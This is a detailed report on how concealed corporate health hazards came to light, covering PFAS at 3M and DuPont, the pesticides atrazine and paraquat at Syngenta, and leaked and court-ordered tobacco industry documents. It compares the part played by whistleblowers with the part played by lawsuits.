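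This argument was reasonable for middle-aged men, but Minnesota Public Radio noted that 3M's studies tended to focus on male plant workers, and such studies can reveal little about pregnant women or small children. Hansen's rat data had already suggested that mothers passed PFOS to their pups. The best-known evidence of harm to people came later, including a 2012 study that found vaccines more likely to fail in children with more PFOS in their blood. In 2024 the EPA called PFOS and PFOA likely carcinogens and said no level of either was safe.

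In 1999, 3M could fairly say that nobody had shown PFOS to be harming the public. But the company knew by about 1980 that PFOS killed laboratory animals, accumulated in the body and was in nearly everyone's blood, and it could have told the public this as well.

### Robert Bilott's documents

A lawsuit over cattle exposed DuPont's most important secrets. In 1998 Wilbur Tennant, who farmed near DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia, told the lawyer Robert Bilott that the company's wastewater seemed to be killing his cows. Bilott sued and obtained tens of thousands of internal documents in discovery. They showed that the farm's water contained PFOA, which DuPont had bought from 3M to make Teflon.

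On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent copies of the most important papers to the EPA. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) reports that he asked the agency to make DuPont stop all manufacturing that involved PFOA. According to Nathaniel Rich in *The New York Times Magazine* (2016), DuPont asked a federal court to stop him from giving the government what he had found, and the court refused. A broad protective order at the start of the case might well have led to a different result.

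The disclosures in Nakayama's memorandum include DuPont's 1981 study of pregnant workers and their babies, which produced the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. They also show that DuPont learned in 1987 that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline for the community allowed, and confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.

In May 1997 the EPA used the plant's waste permit to request "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 data.

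The EPA's charge over the 1981 study was that DuPont had failed to report that the chemical moved from mother to fetus. Press reports have often gone further, describing the study as evidence of birth defects. DuPont told the EPA that it had already submitted similar findings in laboratory animals, and that the human data merely confirmed them. That defence is weak, because regulators want human data to find out whether people respond as animals do, and the EPA had no other human data on the question.

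DuPont employees wrote the papers that Bilott used. One worried in 1994 about a "product stewardship issue" if a Teflon finish contained a suspected carcinogen, and another wrote in 1996 that in the worst case regulators would classify PFOA as a carcinogen. The EPA first saw the 1981 data when Bilott's package arrived, twenty years after the study, so none of these employees had taken it to the agency.

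### Glenn Evers and food packaging

Glenn Evers, a chemical engineer, worked at DuPont for 22 years and helped develop its grease-resistant coatings for food packaging. One of these, Zonyl RP, lined microwave popcorn bags, pizza boxes and fast-food wrappers. It can break down into PFOA in the body.

The FDA had hesitated over Zonyl in the 1960s. It normally wanted a two-year health study of an unfamiliar chemical. According to Crunden and Whittenberg (2022), DuPont halved the amount of coating it planned to use, and its lawyer assured the agency that the substance would get into food only in "exceptional circumstances". The FDA settled for a 90-day test with a large safety margin.

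In 1987 a DuPont scientist, Richard Goldbaum, compared two other coatings with Zonyl RP. Zonyl RP came off the paper at 0.62 parts per million, above the limit of 0.2 agreed with the FDA, while the other two came off at half the limit. Evers said he told Goldbaum and Goldbaum's superior that it would be unethical to keep selling Zonyl RP, and that both replied that they were taking care of it. According to EWG's *Study Results Show Company Found Safer Ways to Coat Food Packaging* (2005), Evers realised only gradually that DuPont had neither told the FDA nor changed the product.

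The environmental campaign group EWG presented Evers to the press in November 2005, 18 years after the test and three years after he lost his job. It also published the 1987 memo and other internal papers. Evers described a document retention programme under which researchers labelled their files with a destruction date and other staff checked that they had complied.

He sued DuPont, claiming it had fired him for his objections. DuPont replied that he had "lost his job in a restructuring", ABC News' *Whistleblower Questions Safety of Food Packaging* (2005) reported. The company told CBS News' *Food Wrapping Under Scrutiny* that he had played little direct part in the matter, and that it had always followed federal requirements and therefore had no obligation to tell the FDA about its tests.

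Evers had reasons to be hostile, because besides his own lawsuit he had worked as an expert witness against DuPont. But the central number was in the memo, so it did not depend on his word. Its health implications were less clear. The FDA said that it still considered the coating safe and that Zonyl leaking from paper "should not be equated to PFOA exposure". EWG's toxicologist agreed that the paper itself contained no PFOA. EWG said DuPont had shelved two better coatings to save money, while *Engineer*, a news report reposted by CorpWatch, attributed the decision to unrelated reasons.

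### Tyrone Hayes and Jon Heylings at Syngenta

Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was never an employee of Syngenta, the Swiss pesticide maker. In the late 1990s, a company whose pesticide business soon became part of Syngenta paid him to study whether atrazine, one of the most widely used American weedkillers, harmed frogs. Hayes has said that the contract let the company control what he published. When he found signs that atrazine disrupted the sexual development of male frogs, his relationship with the company deteriorated, and he ended the arrangement in November 2000, as Rachel Aviv recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

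Hayes then repeated the work without Syngenta's money. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that some male frogs developed ovaries after exposure to 0.1 parts per billion of atrazine, a thirtieth of the federal limit for drinking water.

Syngenta's response became public through a separate lawsuit by Midwestern water suppliers over the cost of removing atrazine, which the company settled in 2012 for $105 million. Court papers unsealed in the case included a communications manager's notes, which listed "discredit Hayes" as the public relations team's first goal. The notes also contained proposals to have his work audited, ask journals to retract it, and investigate his funding and his wife. They are good evidence of what the staff discussed, but they don't show that the company carried out every idea.

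Syngenta also had a scientific case. Researchers it paid failed to reproduce Hayes's results, and in 2007 the EPA concluded that atrazine did not harm the development of frogs' sex organs. The agency relied heavily on studies Syngenta had funded, although it had set requirements for how they were done. Hayes made himself an easier target by sending crude, taunting emails to Syngenta's staff, which the company published. The European Union withdrew atrazine because of groundwater contamination rather than possible harm to frogs.

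Jon Heylings was a toxicologist at ICI, the British company whose pesticide business later became part of Syngenta. ICI's weedkiller paraquat can kill a person who swallows a mouthful, and there is no antidote. The company therefore added a drug to make people vomit before they absorbed a fatal dose.

In 1990 Heylings reviewed the evidence for the amount of this drug in the product and concluded that the amount was far too low. He wrote to his managers that a colleague's 1976 report had misrepresented the results of a small trial in people, and that the product needed about ten times as much. The company did not make that change. Heylings left Syngenta in 2008, raised the matter with the company again about ten years later, and went public in 2021 in *The Paraquat Papers*, an investigation by Crispin Dowler and Laurent Gaberell for Unearthed and Public Eye.

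Syngenta rejected the accusation, saying that it and its predecessors had only sought the most suitable level of the drug and that medical opinion had moved against using more of it. Both sides could be partly right. The 1976 report might have been badly wrong even if a higher dose would have saved few lives, since vomiting can't remove poison the body has already absorbed.

### Penalties and settlements

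DuPont settled with the EPA in December 2005 for $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects. EPA (2005) called the settlement the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. DuPont said the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability", according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

The penalty could in theory have been much larger. Nakayama calculated the maximum for hiding the 1981 data by multiplying the daily fine by the nearly twenty years of silence, which gave $183.8 million for that count alone. He then set out what might go wrong in court:

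- If the judge decided that the silence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work, the agency's own policy would divide the sum by thirty, leaving $6.1 million.
- If the judge counted only the last five years before the complaint, the maximum would fall to $16.6 million.

No judge had ever awarded the EPA the full daily maximum for this kind of violation, so in practice hiding the data for twenty years might have cost DuPont no more than hiding it for five.

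3M paid even less, agreeing in April 2006 to a penalty of $1,521,481 for 244 counts, or about $6,200 each. According to EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006), 3M voluntarily disclosed all of the violations during an audit, including late reports of substantial risks. The company neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. A low penalty may be a sensible way to get a company to open its files, but this one was very low for information that, by the agency's account, was valuable and previously unreported.

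Lawsuits by states, water suppliers and individuals have cost the companies far more. Minnesota sued 3M in 2010 over polluted water, and in 2018 the company agreed to pay $850 million in a settlement (Minnesota Attorney General, 2018). 3M's chief technology officer said at the time that the company did not believe there was a public health issue, in a press release quoted in Fox Business' *3m agrees to pay Minnesota $850M to settle water pollution suit*. The attorney general's office released thousands of internal 3M records.

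In March 2024 a federal court approved 3M's settlement with US public water suppliers. 3M (2024) valued it at up to $10.3 billion in present-day terms, paid over 13 years. The total could reach $12.5 billion, depending on how many water systems need treatment. One drinking water expert told ProPublica that removing the chemicals from all US tap water would probably cost $100 billion.

Several large cases have been resolved since then:

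- In June 2026 Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, agreed to a federal settlement that EPA (2026) valued at over $450 million. It covers pollution in three states. According to WDEF's *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M* (2026), it leaves open DuPont's own liability for past violations.
- In August 2026 a federal judge approved New Jersey's settlements with 3M and the DuPont companies. Water Online's *Federal Court Approves Historic PFAS Settlements Valued At Approximately $2.5 Billion* (2026) puts the DuPont share at over $2 billion, including up to $1.2 billion for cleaning up four industrial sites. Bilott was one of the state's lawyers, according to Taft's *Federal Judge Approves $2.5B in New Jersey PFAS Settlements* (2026).
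- In November 2026 3M agreed to pay $7.35 billion over nine years to people who say that firefighting foam made them ill. MPR News' *3M to pay $7 billion to settle ‘forever chemicals’ firefighting foam claims* (2026) reported that 3M expects between 115,000 and 120,000 eligible plaintiffs, which works out at less than $65,000 each before lawyers' fees. 3M did not admit liability.

3M stopped making PFAS altogether at the end of 2025. In August 2025, after more than five years of permit violations, a federal judge ordered Chemours to stop discharging unlawful amounts of PFAS into the Ohio River from Washington Works, the plant near the Tennants' farm.

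### What the insiders caused and what the lawsuits caused

The insiders deserve most of the credit for 3M's decision in 2000 to stop making PFOS. The decision came ten years before Minnesota sued and almost a year before Bilott wrote to the EPA. 3M had to report Hansen's measurements to the EPA, which then put pressure on the company. The effect of Purdy's letter is harder to judge. The agency had known about PFOS in human blood for ten months when he wrote, but he told its officials what 3M's notice had left out.

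No whistleblower statute played a visible part in this. The duty to report had more effect, because it led 3M itself to send Hansen's results to the EPA, without her knowledge. The duty failed at DuPont, where managers withheld the 1981 study and no employee made them report it. The lawsuit was decisive there, and the EPA's largest count relied on a document that Bilott had supplied.

Evers probably had no effect on the DuPont penalty, although it came only four weeks after he spoke. DuPont was already settling, and none of the eight counts concerned food packaging.

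The later billions came from lawsuits in which lawyers relied partly on what insiders had written years before. Minnesota obtained Purdy's letter and Hansen's notes on Newmark, among other papers, from 3M, and Purdy testified in the state's case. Hansen's public account appeared in May 2024, too late to affect the Minnesota settlement or the one with water suppliers. The instruction not to write things down may have been the most effective form of secrecy at 3M, because lawyers can't obtain records in discovery that were never made.

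The time that outsiders waited varied greatly:

| What the company knew | When it knew | When outsiders learned | How they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS was in the general public's blood | Late 1970s | 1998 (EPA), 2000 (public) | 3M's notices and announcement, after Hansen's tests |
| PFOA crossed the human placenta | 1981 | 2001 (EPA) | Bilott's lawsuit |
| Zonyl RP exceeded the agreed limit | 1987 | 2005 | Evers and internal documents |
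| A toxicologist thought paraquat's vomiting agent far too weak | 1990 | 2021 | Heylings |
| Atrazine appeared to affect frogs | By 2000 | 2002 | Hayes's independent research |

Hayes disclosed his findings much faster than the others. He had a university post that Syngenta could not take away, and he could repeat the experiment with other funding, so he never needed the company's data or permission. Hansen, Purdy, Evers and Heylings could not do the same because their employers owned both their evidence and the laboratories where they might have produced more.

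## Leaked Brown and Williamson documents and what the courts ruled

Merrell Williams copied internal Brown & Williamson records while working as a paralegal at Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a Louisville law firm that was defending the company against lawsuits by cancer patients. He took the $9-an-hour job in 1988, and the firm had him read boxes of the records and mark the sensitive ones for its lawyers. He had a doctorate in theatre and no history of activism, and he smoked the company's Kool cigarettes. Over about four years he smuggled out thousands of pages, some of them in a slit he had cut in the lining of his overcoat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013).

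### How the papers got out

The firm laid Williams off in 1992. He tried and failed to interest an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor in the papers. In 1993 he had a quintuple heart bypass, which he blamed on smoking and the stress of the job.

That July his lawyer, J. Fox DeMoisey, wrote to the firm about an unnamed client who had taken documents because he was "shocked at the fraud and hoax" he found in them. DeMoisey had advised the client to return the papers, since lawyer-client privilege might cover them. But the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) reported that if the health claim did not settle, DeMoisey planned to sue and demand the same papers in discovery.

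DeMoisey told Weiner (1996), in the magazine article *the cigarette papers*, that the two sides had discussed a payment of $2.5 million to keep the documents secret. He said the talks failed because the company also wanted him to promise never to represent a smoker. DeMoisey smoked Marlboros and would not give up his own right to sue their maker. If the company had dropped this demand, the public might never have seen the documents.

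The law firm sued Williams in a Kentucky court in September 1993 for breach of contract and other civil wrongs, and Brown & Williamson joined the case. They said he had signed two agreements never to disclose clients' documents. The judge ordered him to hand over any documents he still had and not to disclose anything he had learned at work, even to his own lawyer. Williams returned two boxes, but he had kept other copies.

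Merrell Williams took the leaked Brown and Williamson documents to Richard Scruggs, the Mississippi lawyer who later represented Jeffrey Wigand. Scruggs and the state's attorney general flew the documents to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, whose House subcommittee was investigating the industry. *The New York Times* published its first story on them on 7 May 1994.

Five days later, a box of 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and a well-known critic of the industry. The only return address was "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who promotes smoking to children. In *Stubbing out the truth*, Glantz (1996) recalled that so many people wanted to see the papers that it became a nuisance, and he gave the papers to the university library.

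### What the papers showed

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. Yeaman also advised the industry to acknowledge a possible link with cancer. He thought this might hurt the companies in court but would free them to help find and remove the harmful substances in smoke. The industry did not take his advice. After the leak, Brown & Williamson released other studies that it said showed nicotine was not addictive.

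A company scientist reported in 1965 that tobacco smoke was "weakly carcinogenic" in animal tests. The finding was modest, but he considered it significant because the industry had done the research itself while publicly denying any link to cancer. Glantz judged that the research by the parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT), was honest and years ahead of academic work. Managers regarded nicotine as a beneficial drug and wanted to deliver it without causing disease.

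Because smokers' lawyers could use such research in court, the company's lawyers took increasing control of it. Frontline's *Act III, Scene 1* quotes two memos by Wells, the staff lawyer whom Wigand accused of cutting the Vancouver minutes. In 1984 Wells wrote that lawyers should be directly involved in all of BAT's work on smoking and health "from conception through every step". Two years later he flagged a project on how smoke particles stay in the lungs, writing, "Such data could be used by the plaintiff."

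Glantz and four colleagues wrote five articles based on the papers, and the articles filled nearly all of the 19 July 1995 issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). According to Weiner, the editors used eight reviewers instead of the usual three and published the articles even though the American Medical Association's lawyers had warned of serious legal retaliation. One article described how the company sent damaging research to its legal department so it could claim privilege. All the association's trustees signed an editorial condemning the industry. The association had taken $18 million from tobacco companies for research in the years after 1964.

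More than 30 commercial publishers rejected the team's book. Some editors found it dull or too technical, but others wanted it until they consulted their lawyers. Diane Wachtell of the New Press said ten lawyers in a row had told her that Brown & Williamson would sue "whether they have grounds or not", and that the cost could close the press. As with CBS, Brown & Williamson does not seem to have needed to threaten anyone. The University of California Press published the book in May 1996, after the university had won in court, and by that September the company had not sued.

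*The Cigarette Papers*, by Glantz, Bero and colleagues, opens with a chapter called "Looking through a Keyhole at the Tobacco Industry". The title is apt because Williams had taken papers that he thought exposed a fraud. They are good evidence of what particular executives and scientists knew, but they can't show how typical they were of the company's files.

### Subpoenas to Congress and the press

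In May 1994 Brown & Williamson set out to trace copies of its leaked documents. The Kentucky judge, Thomas Wine, authorised subpoenas to Waxman, his colleague Ron Wyden and several news organisations. The subpoenas required the two congressmen to bring their papers to the offices of the company's lawyers, and only those lawyers could ask questions.

On 6 June a federal judge in Washington quashed the subpoenas to the congressmen. In *Maddox v. Williams*, Greene (1994) relied mainly on the Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about their legislative work. He held that the clause protected papers a committee was using in an investigation, even if someone had obtained them illegally, provided that the members had taken no part in obtaining them. He also relied on the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal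 law override state law, to find that a state court could not order members of Congress to give their papers to a private litigant.

CBS and one of its reporters had also asked Greene to quash their subpoenas, but he denied the request for lack of jurisdiction because they had never properly moved their dispute into his court. *USA Today* won a separate challenge to its subpoena in Virginia that July. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge quashes tobacco company subpoena* (1994), Judge Paul Sheridan applied a state rule that protects confidential press material from civil litigants unless it is crucial to their claim. The company had not shown that it needed the newspaper's copies or that it had tried to get the information elsewhere.

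The idea that the courts recognised a public-interest right to leak probably comes from a passage near the end of Greene's opinion. He wrote that the papers might support a whistleblower's claim that the company had hidden a danger to health. He added that people have a constitutional right to inform the government of violations of federal law, and that this right overrides contracts and state tort law and protects informers from retaliation.

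But that right covers telling the government about violations of federal law, not telling a newspaper or a library. A company can conceal a serious hazard without breaking federal law. Greene also said he had no opinion on who should win a damages suit between the company and Williams.

The appeal court further reduced the legal weight of Greene's remarks about informers. Silberman (1995), in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees*, upheld the result on the Speech or Debate Clause alone. He rejected the Supremacy Clause argument, which had included those remarks and which the congressmen themselves had declined to defend. Silberman assumed that Williams had stolen the papers and that they were privileged. He wrote that nobody could seriously wish "to encourage Americans to steal other Americans' documents".

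Silberman also did not accept that Congress may always keep stolen papers. He imagined a thief sending a committee the psychiatric records of an unpopular person it was investigating, and doubted that the owner would have no remedy. Brown & Williamson lost because it had asked only to copy the documents. It already had the originals, Scruggs had admitted supplying Congress, and the company couldn't explain how another set of copies would help it recover property or preserve privilege. Silberman and his two colleagues also distanced themselves from Greene's comments on the company's motives and on what the papers probably contained, since none of the judges had seen them.

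### The university library

Brown & Williamson spent months pursuing the wrong academic. News reports had attributed the documents to "a professor", and the company subpoenaed Richard Daynard, a law professor who specialised in tobacco cases. Daynard fought the subpoena, partly to give Glantz time. The company learned that the documents were in a UCSF library in January 1995, when a lawyer in another case argued that they could not be secret because the public could read them there.

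The company demanded that the library return the papers, close them to readers in the meantime and name everyone who had seen them. It also sent private investigators to watch the reading room. Glantz said the demand for the papers' return removed any doubt that they were genuine. When the library refused, the company sued the university, and the papers went to the campus police office until the court could hear the case.

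The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995) lists what the company requested in late May:

- a preliminary injunction, which would have forbidden the university to release the papers before trial
- a receiver, meaning a person appointed by the court to hold them
- a writ of possession, which would have given them back to the company

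The San Francisco Superior Court refused all three on 25 May (date from CDC's *Tobacco Industry Documents*). The university had argued that the documents were already in the public domain and that the First Amendment protected their release. Its lawyer, Christopher Patti, pointed out that nothing was missing from the company's files. The company was therefore asking the court to suppress information rather than return property, and American courts rarely block publication in advance.

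Weiner thought the defence would have been considerably weaker if the box had stayed in Glantz's office. The library had decided to put the papers on CD-ROM, and later on the internet, because its reading room could take only one user at a time. This made the university look like a publisher and its case look like the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War.

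California's Court of Appeal refused on 23 June to keep the papers closed any longer. On 29 June the state's Supreme Court declined without comment to extend a temporary order that had kept them closed. It did not consider the merits, although UCSF describes it as having rejected the company's appeal and Weiner wrote that it had approved the internet posting. The decision set no precedent for other leaked documents, but the library was now free to post the papers and began within a day.

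A House committee tried to end Glantz's grant from the National Cancer Institute, which had partly supported the articles. According to Weiner, Congress had never before singled out one of the institute's grants this way. Congress eventually backed down.

### What happened to Williams

None of these victories released Williams from the Kentucky case. Judge Wine had written in April 1994 that Williams might have found evidence contradicting the industry's claims that smoking was harmless, but Wine did not believe the end justified the means. He did not let Williams discuss the documents with his lawyers until November 1995, when they were already publicly available online. By then the company was asking Wine to hold Williams in criminal contempt, which carried up to six months in prison.

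The Kentucky court ruled again on 22 November 1996. McDermott (2002), in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine*, cites that ruling to support his statement that Williams had defied the injunction by giving stolen documents to lawyers suing the company. He mentions no penalty. McDermott represented another cigarette maker, R.J. Reynolds, but if he cited the ruling accurately, the one court that judged Williams's own conduct found against him, two and a half years after Greene had called him a possible whistleblower.

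Scruggs, rather than any legal protection, saved Williams. He provided Williams with a house, a 30-foot sailboat and $3,000 a month for more than a year, although McDermott describes the house money as an undocumented loan. When a company lawyer asked why anyone would pay him that much a month to do nothing, Williams testified that it was because he was good-looking. Prosecutors never charged him. The company eventually dropped its suits against both men, who agreed not to pursue their own claims, and Scruggs reportedly paid Williams $1.5 million as part of the deal.

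Those payments would have badly damaged Williams's credibility as a witness. They did less to undermine the documents, because the company itself had written them decades before Scruggs met Williams.

### Whether the outcome rewarded theft

After the California ruling, a Brown & Williamson spokesman said the decision "invites any person to steal documents and launder them" through the library so that lawyers could then call them public. Weiner, who considered Williams a hero, conceded that this was hard to argue with. McDermott said the documents had been published so widely that restoring the company's privilege was impractical. A sick smoker would object just as strongly as the company did if a paralegal leaked letters the smoker had written to a lawyer.

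Greene answered that a company could otherwise suppress evidence of any danger, including chemical contamination, by calling the evidence stolen and arguing about that instead. The leak had benefits as well as harms. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker with lung cancer, and Glantz credits the documents with a key role. The FDA was already investigating nicotine and Victor DeNoble had already testified about it when the first story appeared, so Frontline (2008) overstates Williams's role when it claims that none of what followed would have happened without him.

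The objection is stronger for privileged papers than for ordinary research reports. DeMoisey argued that privilege never protects a fraud, which is the crime-fraud exception, but neither Greene nor Silberman decided whether the exception applied to these papers. DeMoisey's original plan to return the papers and demand them again in discovery might have led a judge to read them privately and decide. The Kentucky order made that plan much harder because for two years it forbade Williams to tell his own lawyer what he had read.

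## Court-ordered disclosure compared with insider disclosure in tobacco litigation

According to *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), an article by three of Minnesota's lawyers, Brown & Williamson had given its opponents in court only 1,350 pages of documents before Merrell Williams's leak, about a third as many as Williams made public. It then had to hand over more than four million pages in a single lawsuit, brought by Minnesota. These figures suggest that the courts did far more than insiders to expose the industry. But smokers had been suing since 1954, and for the first thirty years their lawyers obtained almost no internal documents.

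### The New Jersey cases

In the 1980s Marc Edell, a lawyer who represented smokers in New Jersey, was the first to obtain a substantial number of industry documents. His best-known cases were *Cipollone* and *Haines*. In *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, Walburn (1999) estimated that *Cipollone* and the decade's other personal injury cases produced about 1.7 million pages.

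A magistrate at first forbade Edell's clients to publicise what they had found. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group Inc* (Sarokin, 1985), the district judge acknowledged that litigants see such material only because a court compels the other side to produce it, which is a fair argument for some secrecy. But he ruled that the order went too far by also covering documents that the companies had not marked as confidential. *The Wall Street Journal* soon cited his decision when it sought access to documents in a Massachusetts case with an identical order, according to *Public Citizen v. Liggett*.

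An appeals court told the judge to reconsider and ask whether the companies had shown "good cause" for secrecy. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.*, Sarokin (1986) did so and relaxed the order again. The companies then asked the appeals court to cancel the new order and take Sarokin off the cases, but it refused, as its chief judge, Gibbons, recorded in 1987.

The fights over sharing documents mattered because, without access to earlier lawyers' documents, each new smoker's lawyer had to start from nothing. An R.J. Reynolds lawyer wrote in 1988 that the company had won its cases by making its opponents spend all their money. By the early 1990s, smokers had filed 813 claims and taken 23 to trial, according to The New York Review of Books. They won two, including *Cipollone*, but lost both on appeal.

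In *Haines*, Sarokin found enough evidence of fraud in 1992 to override the companies' claims of lawyer-client privilege. He also wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The appeals court threw out the ruling on procedural grounds and, because of such remarks, gave the case to another judge. A year later, after a decade of tobacco litigation, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw because of the cost, while the most important papers were still secret.

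### How Minnesota obtained the indexes

Roberta Walburn and Michael Ciresi, of a Minneapolis law firm, started studying tobacco cases in about 1988. In August 1994 they sued on behalf of the state and Blue Cross, a health insurer, to recover the cost of treating smokers. In a Minnesota Historical Society interview, *Transcript—Roberta Walburn* (2023), Walburn recalled that Edell had told her to get a document depository run by a third party, because the companies' lawyers had brought him a few boxes at a time and he couldn't keep track of what he had seen. The court ordered one in Minneapolis, and a second in Guildford, England, held the papers of British American Tobacco (BAT).

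The companies first offered only the documents they had already produced in other cases. Many lawyers thought these and the Williams papers were enough. Robert Rabin, who had written a history of tobacco litigation, had judged in 1992 that new lawsuits were unlikely to uncover egregious evidence of a cover-up. Minnesota's lawyers rejected the offer and asked for about a hundred categories of documents. The companies responded only with objections, including that they did not understand the terms "smoking and health" and "addictive".

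Walburn's team reasoned that companies that had faced lawsuits for forty years must have catalogued their files. Williams's former job sorting such papers supported that inference. This is the clearest example of an insider helping Minnesota's lawyers decide what to request, and the help came from his job rather than from anything he had copied. The lawyers would probably have requested the indexes anyway.

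In March 1995 the judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ordered the companies to produce any existing indexes. Philip Morris's lead lawyer told Walburn that there were none. She kept asking until another defence lawyer explained that the companies had databases, not indexes. Getting the databases took sixteen months, eight court orders and appeals as far as the US Supreme Court. R.J. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its index.

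The court let Minnesota see only basic facts from the companies' document indexes, such as each document's date, author and title, but these showed its lawyers which people and topics to ask about next. For example, the lawyers had found little about marketing to children until they learned from the indexes that the companies called children "young adults", which a former marketing employee could have told them quickly.

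The companies produced a total of about 35 million pages. Philip Morris, which had produced about 140,000 pages in earlier cases, produced more than six million. Much of the material was irrelevant, including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. Six lawyers did most of the reading, one page at a time, and held a weekly contest for the best find. A favourite was a 1958 report by three British scientists who had toured the American industry and wrote that everyone they met, with one exception, believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

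### The privilege claims

The companies claimed privilege or similar protection for more than 230,000 documents. R.J. Reynolds's list included over 19,000 about scientific research. One was "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies", a 1955 report by company scientist Alan Rodgman. The report contained no legal advice, but the company described it as information to help its lawyers give advice.

Minnesota argued that a company could not make scientific research privileged by sending a copy to a lawyer. It also invoked the crime-fraud exception for papers that did contain legal advice. In May 1997 Judge Fitzpatrick held that the state had made a sufficient initial case on both points. He objected that the companies advertised research that suited them while claiming privilege for research that might not. The Los Angeles Times article *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* noted his warning that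 he had not yet found anyone had committed a crime or fraud.

Fitzpatrick calculated that one lawyer, spending five minutes on each document, would need more than six years to check them all. He therefore had the parties sort the documents into categories, such as scientific research and public statements. Mark Gehan, a local lawyer whom the judge had appointed as special master, read samples and recommended whether to release each category.

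The companies said they were entitled to a ruling on every document. They had a point, because a ruling based on samples will probably release some documents that a judge would have protected after reading them. Minnesota's Supreme Court called a line-by-line review impossible but expressly did not decide whether Fitzpatrick's method was proper. When Gehan told the companies which documents he had picked at random, they promptly dropped many of their privilege claims to those documents. This weakened their argument, because it suggests they had been claiming privilege very freely.

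Gehan, the special master, began with papers from Liggett, the smallest cigarette maker, which had settled with Minnesota in 1997 and given up its privilege. The other companies could still object, because companies that run a joint defence share the privilege in it. *Report of Special Master* describes evidence of a "gentleman's agreement" not to do biological research on smoke in company laboratories. In 1980, a Philip Morris research executive also sent a competitor a list of subjects to avoid, including any attempt to relate human disease to smoking.

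Gehan found that the lawyers' control of research fell within the crime-fraud exception, a firmer conclusion than Fitzpatrick had reached in May. He recommended releasing 834 of roughly 2,000 Liggett documents and, in February 1998, about 39,000 documents from the other companies. On 6 April the US Supreme Court refused to delay the release of the 39,000, and the companies handed them over.

Minnesota's lawyers were under a protective order, so they could publish a document only by attaching it to a motion. The order did not bind Thomas Bliley, a Republican congressman from Virginia, a tobacco state. He had subpoenaed the Liggett documents and put most of them on the internet in December 1997. He also subpoenaed the 39,000 documents and received them when Minnesota did, and they went online too.

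One of these papers concerned Victor DeNoble, the Philip Morris scientist who had studied nicotine in rats. In it, lawyers wrote that their unfavourable analysis of his research probably led the company to dismiss him and close his programme. However, they dated his dismissal to spring 1984 and the letter enclosing the analysis to July, and they had found no internal document that gave a reason. The paper is good evidence that the lawyers considered his work dangerous, but it does little to show that they caused his dismissal.

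### Settlements, archives and the racketeering judgment

Minnesota settled on 8 May 1998, the morning its lawyers were due to finish their closing arguments. The state was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years, and Blue Cross $469 million. The settlement also required the depositories to stay open to the public. Hubert Humphrey III, the state's attorney general, had refused to join the national deal of June 1997, which depended on an act of Congress that never passed. Walburn said Humphrey had insisted on making the documents public.

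In November 1998 the largest companies reached a new agreement with 46 states, the Master Settlement Agreement, worth about $206 billion over 25 years. It required the companies to post documents from the state lawsuits on public websites until 2010. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail* reports that the companies had already promised such websites to head off stricter demands from Congress. The papers in Guildford had no website.

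The Justice Department sued the industry in 1999 under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled, in *United States v. Philip Morris*, that the leading companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. The evidence included internal documents and testimony from former insiders, including DeNoble. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and to keep their document websites running until 2021. She could not make them give up past profits, because an appeals court had ruled that the law did not allow it.

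UCSF, whose library had put Williams's papers online, also became the main archive for the documents from these lawsuits. Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, reported that the library held 136,538,216 pages on 29 May 2025. The box he received in 1994 contained about 4,000 pages, though he now puts the original leaked collection at about 9,000. Either figure is less than 0.01% of the total. The comparison exaggerates what tobacco lawsuits produced, because the library now covers several industries.

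### The two routes compared

Minnesota's 35 million pages are a fairer comparison. Even if only one page in a hundred was useful, that would be 350,000 pages, nearly ninety times as many as in Glantz's box.

| | Williams's leak | Minnesota's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | About 4,000 | About 35 million |
| When the public could read them | 1994 in the press, 1995 online | Mostly from 1998 |
| Cost of obtaining them | Little money, but years of legal trouble | Nearly four years' work by about ten lawyers |
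| Reliability | Genuine papers that one man chose from one group of companies | Genuine papers from the whole industry, with some missing |
| Who could use them | Anyone, once the university had won in court | The lawyers at first, then anyone |
| Who bore the risk | Williams, and later the university | The law firm, which depended on winning to be paid |

The documents from the lawsuit are more reliable than an insider's mainly because readers can check whether someone picked out the worst ones. The companies accused Minnesota's lawyers of doing this. Gehan replied that the companies had produced nothing from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative. Anyone who uses only the Minnesota Select set, the small share of papers the lawyers copied, may still get a skewed picture. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Collections* describes these papers as "incriminating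 documents", and many later cases relied on them.

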